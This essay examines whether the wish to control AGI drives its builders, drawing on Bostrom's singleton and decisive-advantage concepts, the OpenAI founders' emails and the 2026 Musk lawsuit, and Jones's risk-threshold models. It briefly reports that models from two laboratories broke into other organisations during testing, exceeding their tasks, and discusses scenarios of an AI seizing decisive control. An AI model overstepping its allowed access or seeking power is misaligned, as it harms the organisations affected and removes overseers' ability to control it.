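# Power and Control as Incentives for Building AGI

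## What does the argument claim?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI at least as capable as skilled people across nearly all cognitive work. Several of the people trying to build it say it could kill everyone, but they keep building it. In 2023 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, signed a public statement that put the risk of extinction from AI on a level with pandemics, according to ABC11's *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026). In September 2026 both men warned world leaders that the technology could outpace humanity's ability to control it, according to Compton and Lachter's *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs warn AI could threaten humanity without safeguards* (2026). That month Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend), said, "We really do earnestly believe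 AI could kill all humans," as quoted in Business Today's *Machine vs. man*. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both companies, resigned over the same fear. In *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous*, Umoh asks what it means for these leaders to issue such warnings while competing to make the technology more powerful.

In The Week's *Will we heed warnings and slow AI down?*, the AI entrepreneur Brian Roemmele calls the warnings a sales pitch ahead of share offerings, in which a company presents itself as the responsible one. That may explain some of the timing of the 2026 warnings, but it does little to explain the 2023 statement. It also fits Coxon poorly, since he made his accusation as he was leaving.

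Whoever first controls AI far more capable than people might gain lasting power over everyone else, and a person who believes this may accept dangers that nobody would accept for an ordinary product. A developer might also take the same risk for money, out of scientific curiosity, in the hope of curing diseases, or from a conviction that somebody worse will otherwise build it first. The same person can have any of these motives along with a wish for control, which makes the argument about control hard to test.

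### Motives, reasons and psychology

People who make the argument tend to conflate three claims. The first is that the prospect of control drives developers to build AGI. The second is that a decisive lead would be worth a large risk of catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. The third is that believing AGI offers such a prize distorts a developer's judgement of how large the risk is.

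The claims about motives, reasons and psychology can each be true when the other two are false. Suppose a laboratory director must decide whether to train a system that, on the best evidence, carries a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe. If the director wants to rule and knows the odds, but rivals would close any lead within months, only the claim about motives is true. The lead would not justify the risk, and the desire for power has not distorted the director's estimate of it. Now suppose the director works for the salary, does not want power and judges the odds correctly, and a lead really would allow the laboratory to prevent a worse disaster. Only the claim about reasons is true in this case. Finally, suppose the director wants fame for curing a disease, no lead could justify the gamble, and the hope of fame makes a one-in-ten danger look like one in a hundred. Then only the psychological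 claim is true.

What motivates founders, including any desire for power, is a separate question from whether the risk is reasonable, and even a sound case for taking the risk may not be the reason a founder takes it. Founders' letters and conduct are evidence of their motives. Whether a lead would justify a risk depends on the chance of catastrophe, the value of winning and what would happen if the developer held back. Testing claims about distorted judgement requires studies of how people assess danger when they stand to gain from it.

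Writers on the subject often make several claims without separating them. In the essay Keep the Future Human, the physicist Anthony Aguirre argues that companies and nations race because they equate intelligence with power. He writes that they want not only the benefits of superintelligence but also "the power to control who gets access to them and how they're used." This is a claim about motives, and he adds two others almost at once. He says that no human institution could reliably control such a system, which bears on whether anyone has good reason to race. He also says that each racer counts on being the best holder of the power, which comes close to accusing them of biased judgement. Aguirre may be right about all three, but each claim needs its own support. He infers the motive partly from what he thinks the racers leave unsaid, and an unstated motive is hard to check without private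 papers such as the founders' emails.

### Why control of a more capable system would be power

ABC11 treats AGI as a loose term for any AI that equals or beats people at a wide variety of mental work. OpenAI defines it, in a line Aguirre quotes, as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work." OpenAI's definition measures AI against paid jobs, which implies that the prize for building AGI is the money employers now spend on wages.

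Superintelligence is a stronger notion, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every field. In a lecture on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's account of the idea, Wilks (2019) explains that the breadth matters because computers have long beaten people in narrow fields such as arithmetic and chess. Bostrom names speed, collectivity and quality as the attributes of a superintelligence. A system might think as people do but much faster, consist of many minds working together, or think better. Wilks doubts that speed alone could be enough, since very fast calculators have existed for decades and nobody considers them intelligent.

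The argument that intelligence leads to power begins with a comparison between species. Bostrom's short essay *Superintelligence* (2009) observes that humans are dominant because of their brains, not because they are especially strong or have unusually sharp teeth. Their brains also gave them technology, science and complex social organisation. His later book of the same title adds that the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on the gorillas themselves.

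To get from one species dominating another to some people dominating others, the argument requires an owner who can direct the system and whose rivals have nothing comparable. Rulers and company heads have always depended on large numbers of people: soldiers who could refuse to fire, officials who could stall, engineers who could resign. An owner whose AI did the research, the planning, the persuasion and eventually the policing would need far fewer of them, which would weaken one of the main checks ordinary people have on power, their ability to refuse. Amodei calls such a system a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay he published in January 2026. Quartz explains the phrase as millions of AI systems smarter than Nobel laureates, coordinating flawlessly at machine speed. Amodei also writes in the essay that humanity is about to receive "almost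 unimaginable power." Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, has described superintelligence as "something approaching absolute power" in interviews cited by the *Superintelligence FAQ*. He also called it the top risk of the century.

Such statements show that prominent developers connect capability with power, but not that the connection holds. A brilliant adviser without factories, money or armed force has to get them from somebody, which takes time and invites resistance. Power also depends on who holds the systems. Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, a reading guide to Bostrom's book, points out that AI could outperform the rest of humanity's joint efforts and still give nobody a commanding position, if many different parties each controlled some of the copies. Power over other people depends on how much more the holder can do than they can, so if everyone had equally good systems,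 AI might transform the world without necessarily putting anyone in control of it.

Lesser degrees of power can be gained with much less capable AI. Yann LeCun, formerly the chief AI scientist at Meta, thinks fears of an unstoppable AI takeover are overblown, but in TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) he names capture and centralised control of AI as the biggest danger, "because it will mediate all of our information diet." The danger he describes doesn't require superintelligence, only that most people learn about the world through systems that a few firms own.

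### Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage and singleton

The debate uses two terms from Bostrom to describe the extreme case. The older is the singleton, which *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and it has effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxes and territory. A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, a superintelligent machine that nobody could thwart, or even a moral code that spread everywhere and enforced itself. It may contain many kinds of people with different goals, as a liberal state does.

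Bostrom thought that a singleton, or single authority, could end arms races and solve other problems that independent powers cannot solve between them. It could also prevent a state, an elite group or an individual from gaining a decisive technological advantage and using it to harm everyone else or seize enormous resources. In the same note, he warned that a bad singleton would have no outside rivals to overtake it, invade it or take in its emigrants, as other states can when one state goes bad. He added that a singleton, once formed, might last for ever. These benefits and dangers explain why controlling a singleton can appeal to people with no love of power. Someone who thinks a single authority is coming anyway, as Bostrom thought more likely than not, may feel obliged to make sure it is a good one.

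*Superintelligence* (2014) supplied the other term, decisive strategic advantage, which Grace summarizes as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. A leader with this advantage might or might not go on to create a singleton. Bostrom's example is the United States after 1945, which alone had the atomic bomb and proposed to put nuclear technology under international control. According to Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, the plan collapsed when Stalin saw that the Soviet Union could be outvoted. It is uncertain whether the United States could have dominated the world. One commenter under Grace's guide objects that the Soviet Union had already recovered from losing a huge part of its territory and most of its manufacturing in 1941 and 1942, so the loss of a few cities might not have broken it.

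In the fifth chapter of the book, Bostrom asks whether a single AI project could reach such a position. By Grace's account, his answer depends on the gap between the leading project and the next. He noted that the leaders in earlier technological races were usually a few months to a few years ahead, and that such a lead would matter more the faster AI improved. The extreme case is an intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up the improvement of AI. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who contributed a dissent to Grace's guide, replied that new technologies normally spread before a small group can exploit them, so anyone who predicts a decisive advantage needs to explain why AI is unusual.

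Bostrom himself largely feared that the machine, rather than a human group, would gain control. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* sets out the reasoning of his book *Superintelligence* as numbered premises, in which a "superintelligent agent" acquires the decisive strategic advantage. In the publisher's summary of the book, humanity's fate likewise depends on the machine's actions. Bostrom also thought a machine was more likely than a human group to use its advantage to form a singleton. People hesitate to risk everything they have for an even chance of doubling it, but an artificial system might not.

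That outcome would be a loss of control, in which AI systems act against their developers' intentions and nobody can stop them. It differs from misuse, in which a state or a criminal directs a dangerous system that works as intended. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations during testing. Those models exceeded their tasks, but this falls well short of loss of control, which also requires that no one can intervene. Coxon seems to have meant something of this kind when he warned of superhuman systems that would "acquire real power and resources," as quoted in The New Indian Express' *Why tech leaders call for slower AI development worldwide*. In his warning the AI itself gains the power, whereas the argument from the prize assumes that a person or an institution will hold the advantage at the end. Bostrom's book, which gave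 the prize its name, mostly explains how that assumption could fail. Its early readers included Elon Musk and Altman, who both helped to found OpenAI in 2015. Musk publicly agreed in 2014 that AI might be more dangerous than nuclear weapons, and in 2015 Altman called the book the best thing he had read on the risks of AI.

### A company's prize and a state's

Companies and governments race for somewhat different things. Aguirre argues that AGI attracts companies because it can replace workers one for one, whereas less capable AI only makes workers more productive. Labour costs are a large part of a world economy of about $100 trillion a year. If, for illustration, wages make up half of that and AI takes over a tenth of paid work at half the price, its suppliers would collect $2.5 trillion a year. Firms can share this revenue, so the one in second place can still grow rich, and governments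 can still tax, regulate or take over both it and the leader.

For states, the prize is military and closer to all or nothing. Aguirre describes defence and intelligence leaders who see AGI as perhaps the greatest change in warfare since nuclear weapons, and who fear that the first country to have it could gain an insurmountable advantage. Politicians talk in similar terms. Hindustan Times' *What exactly are the AI chiefs suddenly so worried about?* quotes President Trump, who wrote "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" in September 2026, and reports a warning from the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, that hasty regulation would lose the race to China. These remarks are weak evidence that either man expects AI to lead to world domination, because both were arguing against new rules at the time and "winning" may mean only exports and prestige.

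If a company's lead became decisive, its owners would hold the power that states compete for. Bostrom distinguished the people who work on a project from those who control it, and he expected that governments that saw an intelligence explosion coming might monitor the developers or take over the project. Founders who hope to shape the future therefore have to get ahead of other firms and also prevent their own governments from taking control of their projects.

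### Who is racing in late 2026

Three American companies lead in building advanced AI. *AI #195* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a newsletter of 19 November, lists new models from each of them: Claude Fable 5.2 from Anthropic, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol from OpenAI, and Hydrogen and Neon from Google. It puts Astra level with Fable on one index of general capability and three points behind on another, so the gap between the best released models is small. Meta and Musk's xAI also build advanced models. China is the other country in the race. CNN's John Liu, quoted in The Week, describes it as lagging, but it has given no sign that it would match an American slowdown. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Anthropic listed its shares in November at a valuation of $1.3 trillion. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin,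 2026), published on 30 November, reports that Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman want AI laboratories to agree on how intelligent superintelligence may become, with safeguards in place before each increase.

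## What do the founders' own papers show about the wish to control AGI?

Founders seldom publish private papers that reveal their motives, but a lawsuit has made many of those from OpenAI's founders public. Elon Musk sued OpenAI, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman in 2024, accusing them of betraying the nonprofit he had helped to found, and both sides released emails, messages and notes that suited their case. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects the correspondence in date order. The most informative part covers 2015 to early 2018, when the founders were already arguing about who would control AGI, though nobody was close to building it.

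### A rival to Google

On 25 May 2015 Altman, who then ran the startup incubator Y Combinator, emailed Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI and had concluded "almost definitely not." Since it would happen anyway, he thought it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. Google had bought DeepMind, a leading AI laboratory, the year before. Altman did not say what Google would do wrong. He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through some sort of nonprofit, while its researchers would earn startup-like pay if it worked. He mentioned public benefit, good pay and beating a rival within a few lines, without ranking them.

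A month later he sent a fuller plan. The laboratory would create the first general AI and use it for "individual empowerment," which he called the distributed version of the future and the one that seemed safest. A foundation would own the technology and use it for the good of the world. When it wasn't clear what that meant, five people would decide: Altman, Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Musk replied, "Agree on all."

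This board would have had the final say on how to use the most powerful technology in the world, and one of its members had picked the other four. That arrangement went beyond a charity's ordinary need for a board to settle hard cases. As a limit, Altman proposed that whoever ran the team should probably not sit on the board. He later became chief executive himself. By November the proposed board consisted of Altman, Musk and Ilya Sutskever, the researcher who would lead OpenAI's scientific work, with two outsiders to be added later. Altman also wanted a bylaw requiring the board's consent before the release of any technology that might endanger humanity.

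The founders announced OpenAI in December 2015 as a defence against concentrated power. Altman wrote in a draft of the announcement that AI should "not be concentrated in the hands of the few." Within a month the founders had qualified this in private. A correspondent had warned Musk that giving AI away might increase the danger. Sutskever agreed that it would make sense to be less open as AI came closer, because an unscrupulous person with enough hardware could use published work to build an unsafe system. The "Open" in the name, he wrote, meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and it was "totally OK to not share the science." Musk answered, "Yup." Sutskever's reason was safety, which is a respectable one, but withholding the science would also have left the founders with knowledge that others lacked, the same result that acting on a wish for control would have had.

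Musk feared DeepMind at this time. In February 2016 Brockman asked him how much to pay new researchers, and Musk told him to go higher. He wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be really bad news because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy." This is a competitor's description, so it is poor evidence of what DeepMind intended. But Musk wrote it to colleagues while discussing salaries, which makes it better evidence of his own beliefs. His public explanation two months later agreed with this private one. When a *New York Times* journalist asked for his reaction to Mark Zuckerberg's criticism, he told an aide that no one company or person should control AI's power, and added, "That is why we created OpenAI."

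### The negotiations of 2017

By the summer of 2017 the founders had decided that a charity could not pay for what they wanted to build. Sutskever told Musk in July that OpenAI needed to expand from 600 graphics processors to 5,000, and guessed that AGI would take less than $10 billion of hardware. He also wanted to "lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage." He wrote that with enough funding they had a real chance of setting the initial conditions under which AGI would be born. The same month Musk forwarded an article about China's AI ambitions and remarked that the Chinese would do whatever it took to obtain OpenAI's work. Brockman replied by proposing that OpenAI stay a nonprofit until the end of the year, become a for-profit company in 2018, and become a government project at an unstated date.

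The founders then had to settle who would run the company. In late August, Shivon Zilis, a go-between, sent Musk notes on what Brockman and Sutskever wanted. They could accept Musk having a good deal of control at first. Their one firm condition was an "ironclad agreement" that no single person would have absolute control of AGI and that power over the company was guaranteed to spread after two or three years. Musk found this "very annoying" and told Zilis to encourage them to start their own company.

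Talks resumed anyway, and in early September Brockman reported that Musk seemed fairly immovable on owning between 50 and 60 per cent. Under the terms Musk set out on 13 September, he would have the right to appoint four directors, while Altman, Brockman and Sutskever would in practice hold three seats. He would "unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly." The board would grow to twelve or sixteen members, and at sixteen his four seats would give him a quarter of the votes. He wrote that if everyone else they had invited to join was truly against them, "we should probably lose."

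Taken alone, these terms describe a temporary majority. They also required all but one of the existing directors to approve each new member. With four of the first seven seats, Musk could have refused every newcomer and kept his majority for as long as he liked. The promise that control would change quickly therefore depended on his continuing to want it to. OpenAI (2024), in a timeline published during the lawsuit, introduces this email by quoting the words about initial control and stops before the clause that follows them, although the whole email appears further down. The timeline also reports that Musk had a public benefit corporation registered on 15 September as the proposed new structure. (This is a for-profit company with a stated social purpose.)

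Five days later, Sutskever sent Musk and Altman a letter on behalf of himself and Brockman. They told Musk that the structure gave him "a path where you end up with unilateral absolute control over the AGI." Musk had said he did not want such control, but he had insisted on being chief executive so that everyone would know who was in charge, even though he said he hated the job. Sutskever and Brockman took this as a sign that he would not give up control when the time came. Musk had argued that their real protection was their freedom to leave. They disagreed, because once a company was on track to AGI, it would matter more than anyone who might resign from it.

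They wrote that they shared Musk's fear that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, could create an "AGI dictatorship." They argued that it made no sense to respond to that fear with a structure in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose. This argument holds whether or not Musk wanted to rule, because it concerns what the structure would have let him do.

They also questioned Altman's motives. They credited him with resisting Musk over long-term control, but they could not understand why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him, and said his stated reasons had changed. They asked him, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?" and how it connected to his political goals.

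The letter may be most useful for what Brockman and Sutskever admitted about themselves. They had let the hope of a financial return in two or three years drive their decisions, and they had not pressed the question of control because they thought their shares were good enough, "so why worry?" Money had distracted them from the danger of one man controlling AGI. People rarely admit to a discreditable motive they didn't have, so this admission deserves more trust than their guesses about the other two founders' motives.

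Musk answered nine minutes later that this was the final straw and that he would stop funding OpenAI until the others firmly committed to staying. Otherwise, he wrote, he was "just being a fool" who was paying for their startup. He did not respond to the charge about dictatorship. Altman replied that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit.

Brockman's private journal shows that the matter was still open on 6 November. After an account of the nonprofit's options, he wrote that "the true answer is that we want him out." He also noted that he and his colleagues then had "this great position of power," which could quickly go away, and that it would be wrong to take the nonprofit from Musk by converting it without him. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) says that Musk seemed intent on starting a competitor at Tesla, his car company, and that his need for absolute control had blocked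 every way of raising money. That may be so, but the entry suggests that Musk was not the only one of the four who cared about control.

At the end of January 2018 Musk wrote that OpenAI was on a path to certain failure against Google. Andrej Karpathy, whom Musk had recruited from OpenAI to Tesla, suggested attaching OpenAI to Tesla, whose revenue would pay for AI research. Musk endorsed this as the only path with any hope, though he thought the chance of becoming a counterweight to Google was small even then. Brockman preferred to expand OpenAI, and he warned against a desperate race: "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies." He listed this caution among the things OpenAI needed to keep the moral high ground, which he called its biggest tool. Musk left the board in February. In December he wrote that he put OpenAI's chance of being relevant beside Google at zero without a dramatic change.

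### The trial of 2026

The case reached a jury in Oakland, California, in the spring of 2026. Musk wanted tens of billions of dollars in damages, the reversal of OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit company, and the removal of Altman and Brockman. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* reports that he cast himself as the defender of the original safety mission. According to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026), however, he testified that he made the 2017 demands because he was the largest backer, thought his equity should reflect that, and had begun to lose confidence in Altman and Brockman during the negotiations. He put his contribution at about $38 million in donations and rent, compared with the $1 billion he had first pledged.

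Altman told the jury that Musk's insistence on complete control had made him "extremely uncomfortable." He testified that Musk had said he wanted it only in the early days but would not sign a contract saying so. The emails partly support this account. Zilis's notes confirm that the other founders asked for a binding time limit, and Musk's reply to her shows that he disliked their conditions, though not which one annoyed him.

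Altman's most striking claim is less well supported. He recalled that the co-founders asked Musk what would happen to his control when he died, and that Musk "said something like" he hadn't thought about it a ton, but maybe he should pass it to his children. OpenAI had made a similar claim in January, when it was already preparing for trial. Altman described a passing thought and did not claim to remember the exact words, but Axios reported more firmly that Musk wanted control to pass to his children. Even the weaker version matters if it is accurate, because someone who sees control of AGI as property he might leave to his heirs is not treating it as a short-term safeguard. But the only evidence for it is what people Musk was suing remembered almost nine years after the conversation.

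Musk's lawyer opened the cross-examination by asking Altman whether he was completely trustworthy. Former directors had testified that the board removed Altman in 2023 for a pattern of behaviour involving his honesty and his resistance to their oversight. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, said that Altman had undermined her and did not always tell the truth. She also recalled Musk "creating chaos" among the executives. Brockman also testified, after Musk's lawyers had used his journal to argue that he and Sutskever had secretly planned a for-profit company. OpenAI replied that the two had shared their preference with Musk and his staff.

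Musk and OpenAI both quoted selectively. In one filing, Musk said he had insisted in 2017 that OpenAI remain "essentially [a] philanthropic endeavor." According to the notes of the call that OpenAI published, he was asking how to move from a nonprofit to something essentially philanthropic that was also "B-corp or C-corp or something," meaning some kind of company. The filing left out the reference to a company. OpenAI had similarly quoted Musk's demand for initial control without his promise that this control would change.

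On 18 May the nine jurors took less than two hours to find unanimously that Musk had sued too late. The jury was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its finding the same day (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). The limit was three years, and the jurors did not rule on the merits of Musk's complaint (Fortune, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI*, 2026). They also did not rule on OpenAI's defence that Musk had acted with "unclean hands" by trying to hire away its employees for a rival business (Law360, *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*). OpenAI therefore won without the court deciding whether Altman had betrayed the mission or Musk had tried to capture it. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal (DW).

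### New laboratories as answers to rivals

This history may show a pattern in which someone fears that a rival will control AGI, starts a laboratory to prevent it, and becomes the person the next founder fears. OpenAI fits the first part well. Altman proposed it as an alternative to Google before it had a name, and Musk cited fear of DeepMind as a reason to hire faster. It also fits the second part, because within two years Musk's colleagues worried that he would control AGI, as he had worried that Hassabis would.

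Musk's motives for starting xAI are harder to establish. He started it in March 2023, according to OpenAI, five years after he left OpenAI's board. In his 2018 emails, he repeatedly expressed fear of Google and wanted Tesla to be a counterweight. By 2023 he also had to worry about OpenAI, a rival that had refused to let him run it. At the trial, Altman attributed Musk's hostility to jealousy of OpenAI's success, and OpenAI's lawyers called the suit an attempt to undermine a competitor, but both explanations come from his opponents. Musk's emails from 2015 to 2018 cannot establish what he wanted in 2023. His early concern about concentrated power is compatible with a sincere attempt to balance OpenAI, a wish to own what he had failed to get in 2017, or both.

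Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. The private evidence about his reasons is third-hand. *The problem with OpenAI is Sam himself*, a hostile online essay, takes its title from a conclusion about Sam Altman in Amodei's notes, which the journalists Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported in *The New Yorker*. According to the essay, Amodei also wrote that Altman's words were "almost certainly bullshit." If the notes are genuine, they show that Amodei distrusted Altman, the man in charge. Anthropic fits a pattern in which distrust leads to a new competitor. But people in every industry leave bosses they distrust, so the notes don't show that Amodei feared Altman would rule through AGI.

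In 2023, distrust led to an attempt to remove a laboratory's head rather than to a new laboratory. *Sam Altman May Control Our Future* (2026), Farrow and Marantz's investigation, opens that autumn with Sutskever sending secret memos to three fellow board members, who had been discussing whether Altman and Brockman were fit to run the company. Sutskever had questioned Altman's motives in writing six years earlier. This time he and other directors dismissed Altman, who returned five days later after employees protested. Altman's plan had, since 2015, included a board that could restrain whoever ran the laboratory, but this failed when the directors tried it.

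In April 2026, shortly after the *New Yorker* article appeared, somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house, and he responded with a personal blog post. PC Gamer's *It has a real 'ring of power' dynamic to it* quotes his explanation for the "Shakespearean drama" between AI companies, which is that once people see AGI they cannot unsee it. He wrote that the effect resembles the ring of power in *The Lord of the Rings* and "makes people do crazy things." By the ring he meant "the totalizing philosophy of 'being the one to control AGI,'" not AGI itself. The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home* (2026) quotes his remedy, which was to share the technology broadly and "for no one to have the ring." He added that OpenAI wanted to be a voice and a stakeholder without having all the power.

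Altman has known most of the people in this story, so his opinion that the wish to control AGI drives them carries some weight. But he was weeks away from testifying against Musk when he wrote it, and in the same post he took pride in having resisted Musk's push for control. Musk had already said that the ring had corrupted Altman, and when an interviewer asked Altman about this at a TED conference, he asked for examples. *OpenAI 13 Altman at TED and OpenAI cutting corners on safety* lists eight, starting with OpenAI's move away from a pure nonprofit, and notes the interviewer's remark that the charge could plausibly apply to Musk as well. In August 2026 Altman warned on a podcast that a handful of companies or people might end up controlling AI, as SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears* (2026) reports. TechRadar's *The right approach is for people to deeply control the future* took the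 remark as a reference to Amodei.

OpenAI's conduct only partly matches Altman's remedy. He called for democratic control of AI, but the company had lobbied against SB 1047, a Californian bill to set safety standards for the most advanced AI developers, according to Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts*. An email Altman sent to OpenAI's board in October 2022 raises similar doubts. He wanted to release a model about as capable as GPT-3 that people could run on their own computers, before another company did. He wrote that this would discourage others from releasing similar models and that it "makes it harder for new efforts to get funded." Willison, who posted the email on his weblog, says it became public during the lawsuit. Giving the model away would have spread the technology, as Altman's public principles require, but it would also have hindered new competitors.

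### Reading motives from the papers

Musk's proposal to attach OpenAI to Tesla shows why conduct alone is a poor guide to motive, since any one of several considerations could have led a person to make it. The proposal would have put the laboratory inside a company he ran and raised money to compete with Google, which he feared. Karpathy expected it to increase Tesla's value, so it would probably have made Musk richer. And if Google really was the greater danger, the proposal might have been good for everybody.

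Motives are easier to tell apart when someone has to choose between them. By this test, money explains Altman and Musk less well than it explains most founders. Altman has said he holds no direct stake in OpenAI. At the trial, though, he confirmed an indirect stake through Y Combinator, and Musk's lawyers listed companies that did business with OpenAI while Altman held shares in them. OpenAI says Musk several times declined equity in the for-profit arm it created in 2019. But in 2017 he had wanted a majority stake, and his co-founders remember him saying he needed $80 billion for a city on Mars.

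At one point, Musk did put control first. He could have kept funding a lab he didn't run, but he stopped when his colleagues refused his terms. Someone who only wanted to prevent a DeepMind monopoly might have accepted the refusal. But the letter that ended the talks had also given him grounds to think his partners might leave with what he had paid for, and a few months later he told them that OpenAI could not compete on the money it had. By OpenAI's account, he told the others he needed full control because he had been burned before by not having it, a reason an investor in any business might give.

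Willingness to accept binding limits is better evidence of motive than declarations about the good of humanity, because a person who wants power would be reluctant to accept such limits. Brockman and Sutskever wrote that they would give up equity and personal control and make themselves "easily firable" to work with Musk, which is hard to reconcile with a strong wish to rule. But they were writing to a man whose money they needed, and by November they wanted him gone. Altman's record is mixed. He proposed a board with the power to withhold dangerous technology and resisted a structure that favoured Musk, but he also wanted to be chief executive for reasons his closest colleagues could not understand, and directors who later tried to oversee him testified that he resisted.

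The papers are an incomplete record. Lawyers chose most of the documents, some passages are redacted, and the founders settled a good deal by phone or in person. Emails to a donor are also attempts to persuade him. Brockman's journal is different because he was not writing for an audience. In it, he worried about lying to Musk and, within a few lines, enjoyed the prospect of outdoing him at raising money.

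The evidence for a wish to control AGI is therefore stronger in the fights over who would lead OpenAI than in the decision to found it. Altman had concluded that nobody could stop AI before he and Musk founded the company. Anyone who accepts that premise and distrusts Google has a reason to build AGI without wanting power over others. In 2017, while still afraid of Google, the founders nearly gave one man the kind of control they had set out to prevent.

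## How much risk could the prize justify if there were no rival?

Whether building AGI is a good gamble is a separate question from why the founders wanted to build it. The easiest case to judge is a builder with no competitor, who can leave AGI unbuilt and be sure that nobody else will build it. OpenAI's founders never thought they were in this position, but the case shows how much risk the prize could justify without any danger from a rival.

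### The risk threshold

Suppose that building AGI can end only in success or in catastrophe. Call the value of success to the builder V, the value of the status quo S and the value of catastrophe D, and let p be the probability of catastrophe. Building then has an expected value of (1 − p)V + pD, the average of the two outcomes weighted by how likely each is. Leaving AGI unbuilt has the value S. Building comes out ahead when (1 − p)V + pD is greater than S, which happens when V − S is greater than p(V − D). The condition is therefore:

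p < (V − S) / (V − D)

The right-hand side is the builder's risk threshold, the highest probability of catastrophe at which building looks better than not building. It equals the builder's potential gain over the status quo divided by the difference in value between the best and worst outcomes.

Suppose D is 0 and S is 1. A builder for whom success is worth 10 has a threshold of 9/10 and accepts a risk of up to 90 per cent. A bystander for whom success is worth only 1.25 has a threshold of 0.25/1.25 and accepts up to 20 per cent. Even if they agree about the facts and both put the chance of catastrophe at 50 per cent, the builder wants to go ahead and the bystander wants to stop. They would agree on what to do only if better evidence moved their estimate below 20 per cent or above 90.

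Setting D at 0 counts extinction only as the loss of the lives people now have. Someone who also counts the generations who would never be born will set D lower. If D is −10, the builder's threshold falls from 90 per cent to 9/20, or 45 per cent, and the bystander's falls from 20 per cent to about 2 per cent. But counting future people can also raise V, because success might protect them from other dangers or give them better lives, so it does not always favour caution.

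The formula compares only building now with never building, and it assumes expected value is the right guide even when everyone's life is at stake. A rival would change S from a world without AGI to one in which somebody else may build it.

### What extra wealth or power is worth

V, S and D measure how much the outcomes matter to a person, not how much money they bring. If success would multiply a founder's fortune by ten, the founder's threshold would be 90 per cent if the extra money made life ten times as good, but only about 9 per cent if it made life a tenth better (V = 1.1). The second assumption is closer to the truth for most people, since a first house matters more to them than a tenth.

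Power may not lose its value in the same way. Someone who wants to abolish poverty, spread a religion or settle other planets can use all the resources there are, so for them V keeps rising with the size of the prize. At a V of 100, the threshold is already 99 per cent. People who expect to do immense good with control of AGI can therefore persuade themselves, without any bad intentions, to take greater risks than people who only want to be rich.

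### Jones's trade-off between growth and extinction

The economist Charles Jones has worked out how much the risk worth taking depends on the value of extra wealth. According to *What point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise*, an article from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR), he had noticed AI developers admitting that their technology might be more dangerous than nuclear weapons, and he did some rough calculations that surprised him. These led to two models, which *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) presents as a way to see which assumptions matter rather than as an answer.

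In the simpler model, society chooses how many years to run an AI that raises consumption by 10 per cent a year. Each year of use also carries a 1 per cent chance of ending humanity, a figure Jones says he made up. As people grow richer, they have more to lose and less need of further growth, so at some point they should stop. That point comes when the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, equals the growth rate divided by the annual risk, which here is ten. In the United States the value is about six, because economists value a year of life at around $250,000 and average consumption is around $40,000. Society should therefore run the AI until the value rises from six to ten.

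How long this takes depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists describe with a number called γ (gamma). When γ is 1, utility is logarithmic, and every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. The value of a year of life then reaches ten only after consumption has grown 55-fold, which takes 40 years and carries an accumulated extinction risk of about one in three. When γ is 2, consumption has to grow by only 57 per cent, which takes four and a half years and carries a risk of about 4 per cent. If the annual danger is 2 per cent instead of 1, growth divided by risk is five, which is already below six, so society should never switch the AI on, even with logarithmic utility. Nobody knows the annual danger to within a factor of two, and in this model doubling it can change the best choice from using the AI for 40 years to never using it.

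In Jones's second model, society risks extinction only once, when it adopts the AI. The highest risk it should accept is one minus the ratio of welfare without AI to welfare with it, which is the threshold formula with D at 0. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 per cent a year and 1 per cent of people die each year. Successful AI raises growth to 10 per cent or, in the extreme case, delivers infinite consumption immediately. It may also halve the death rate, doubling life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The table gives the highest acceptable risk in each case.

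| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, longer lives | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost logarithmic) | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

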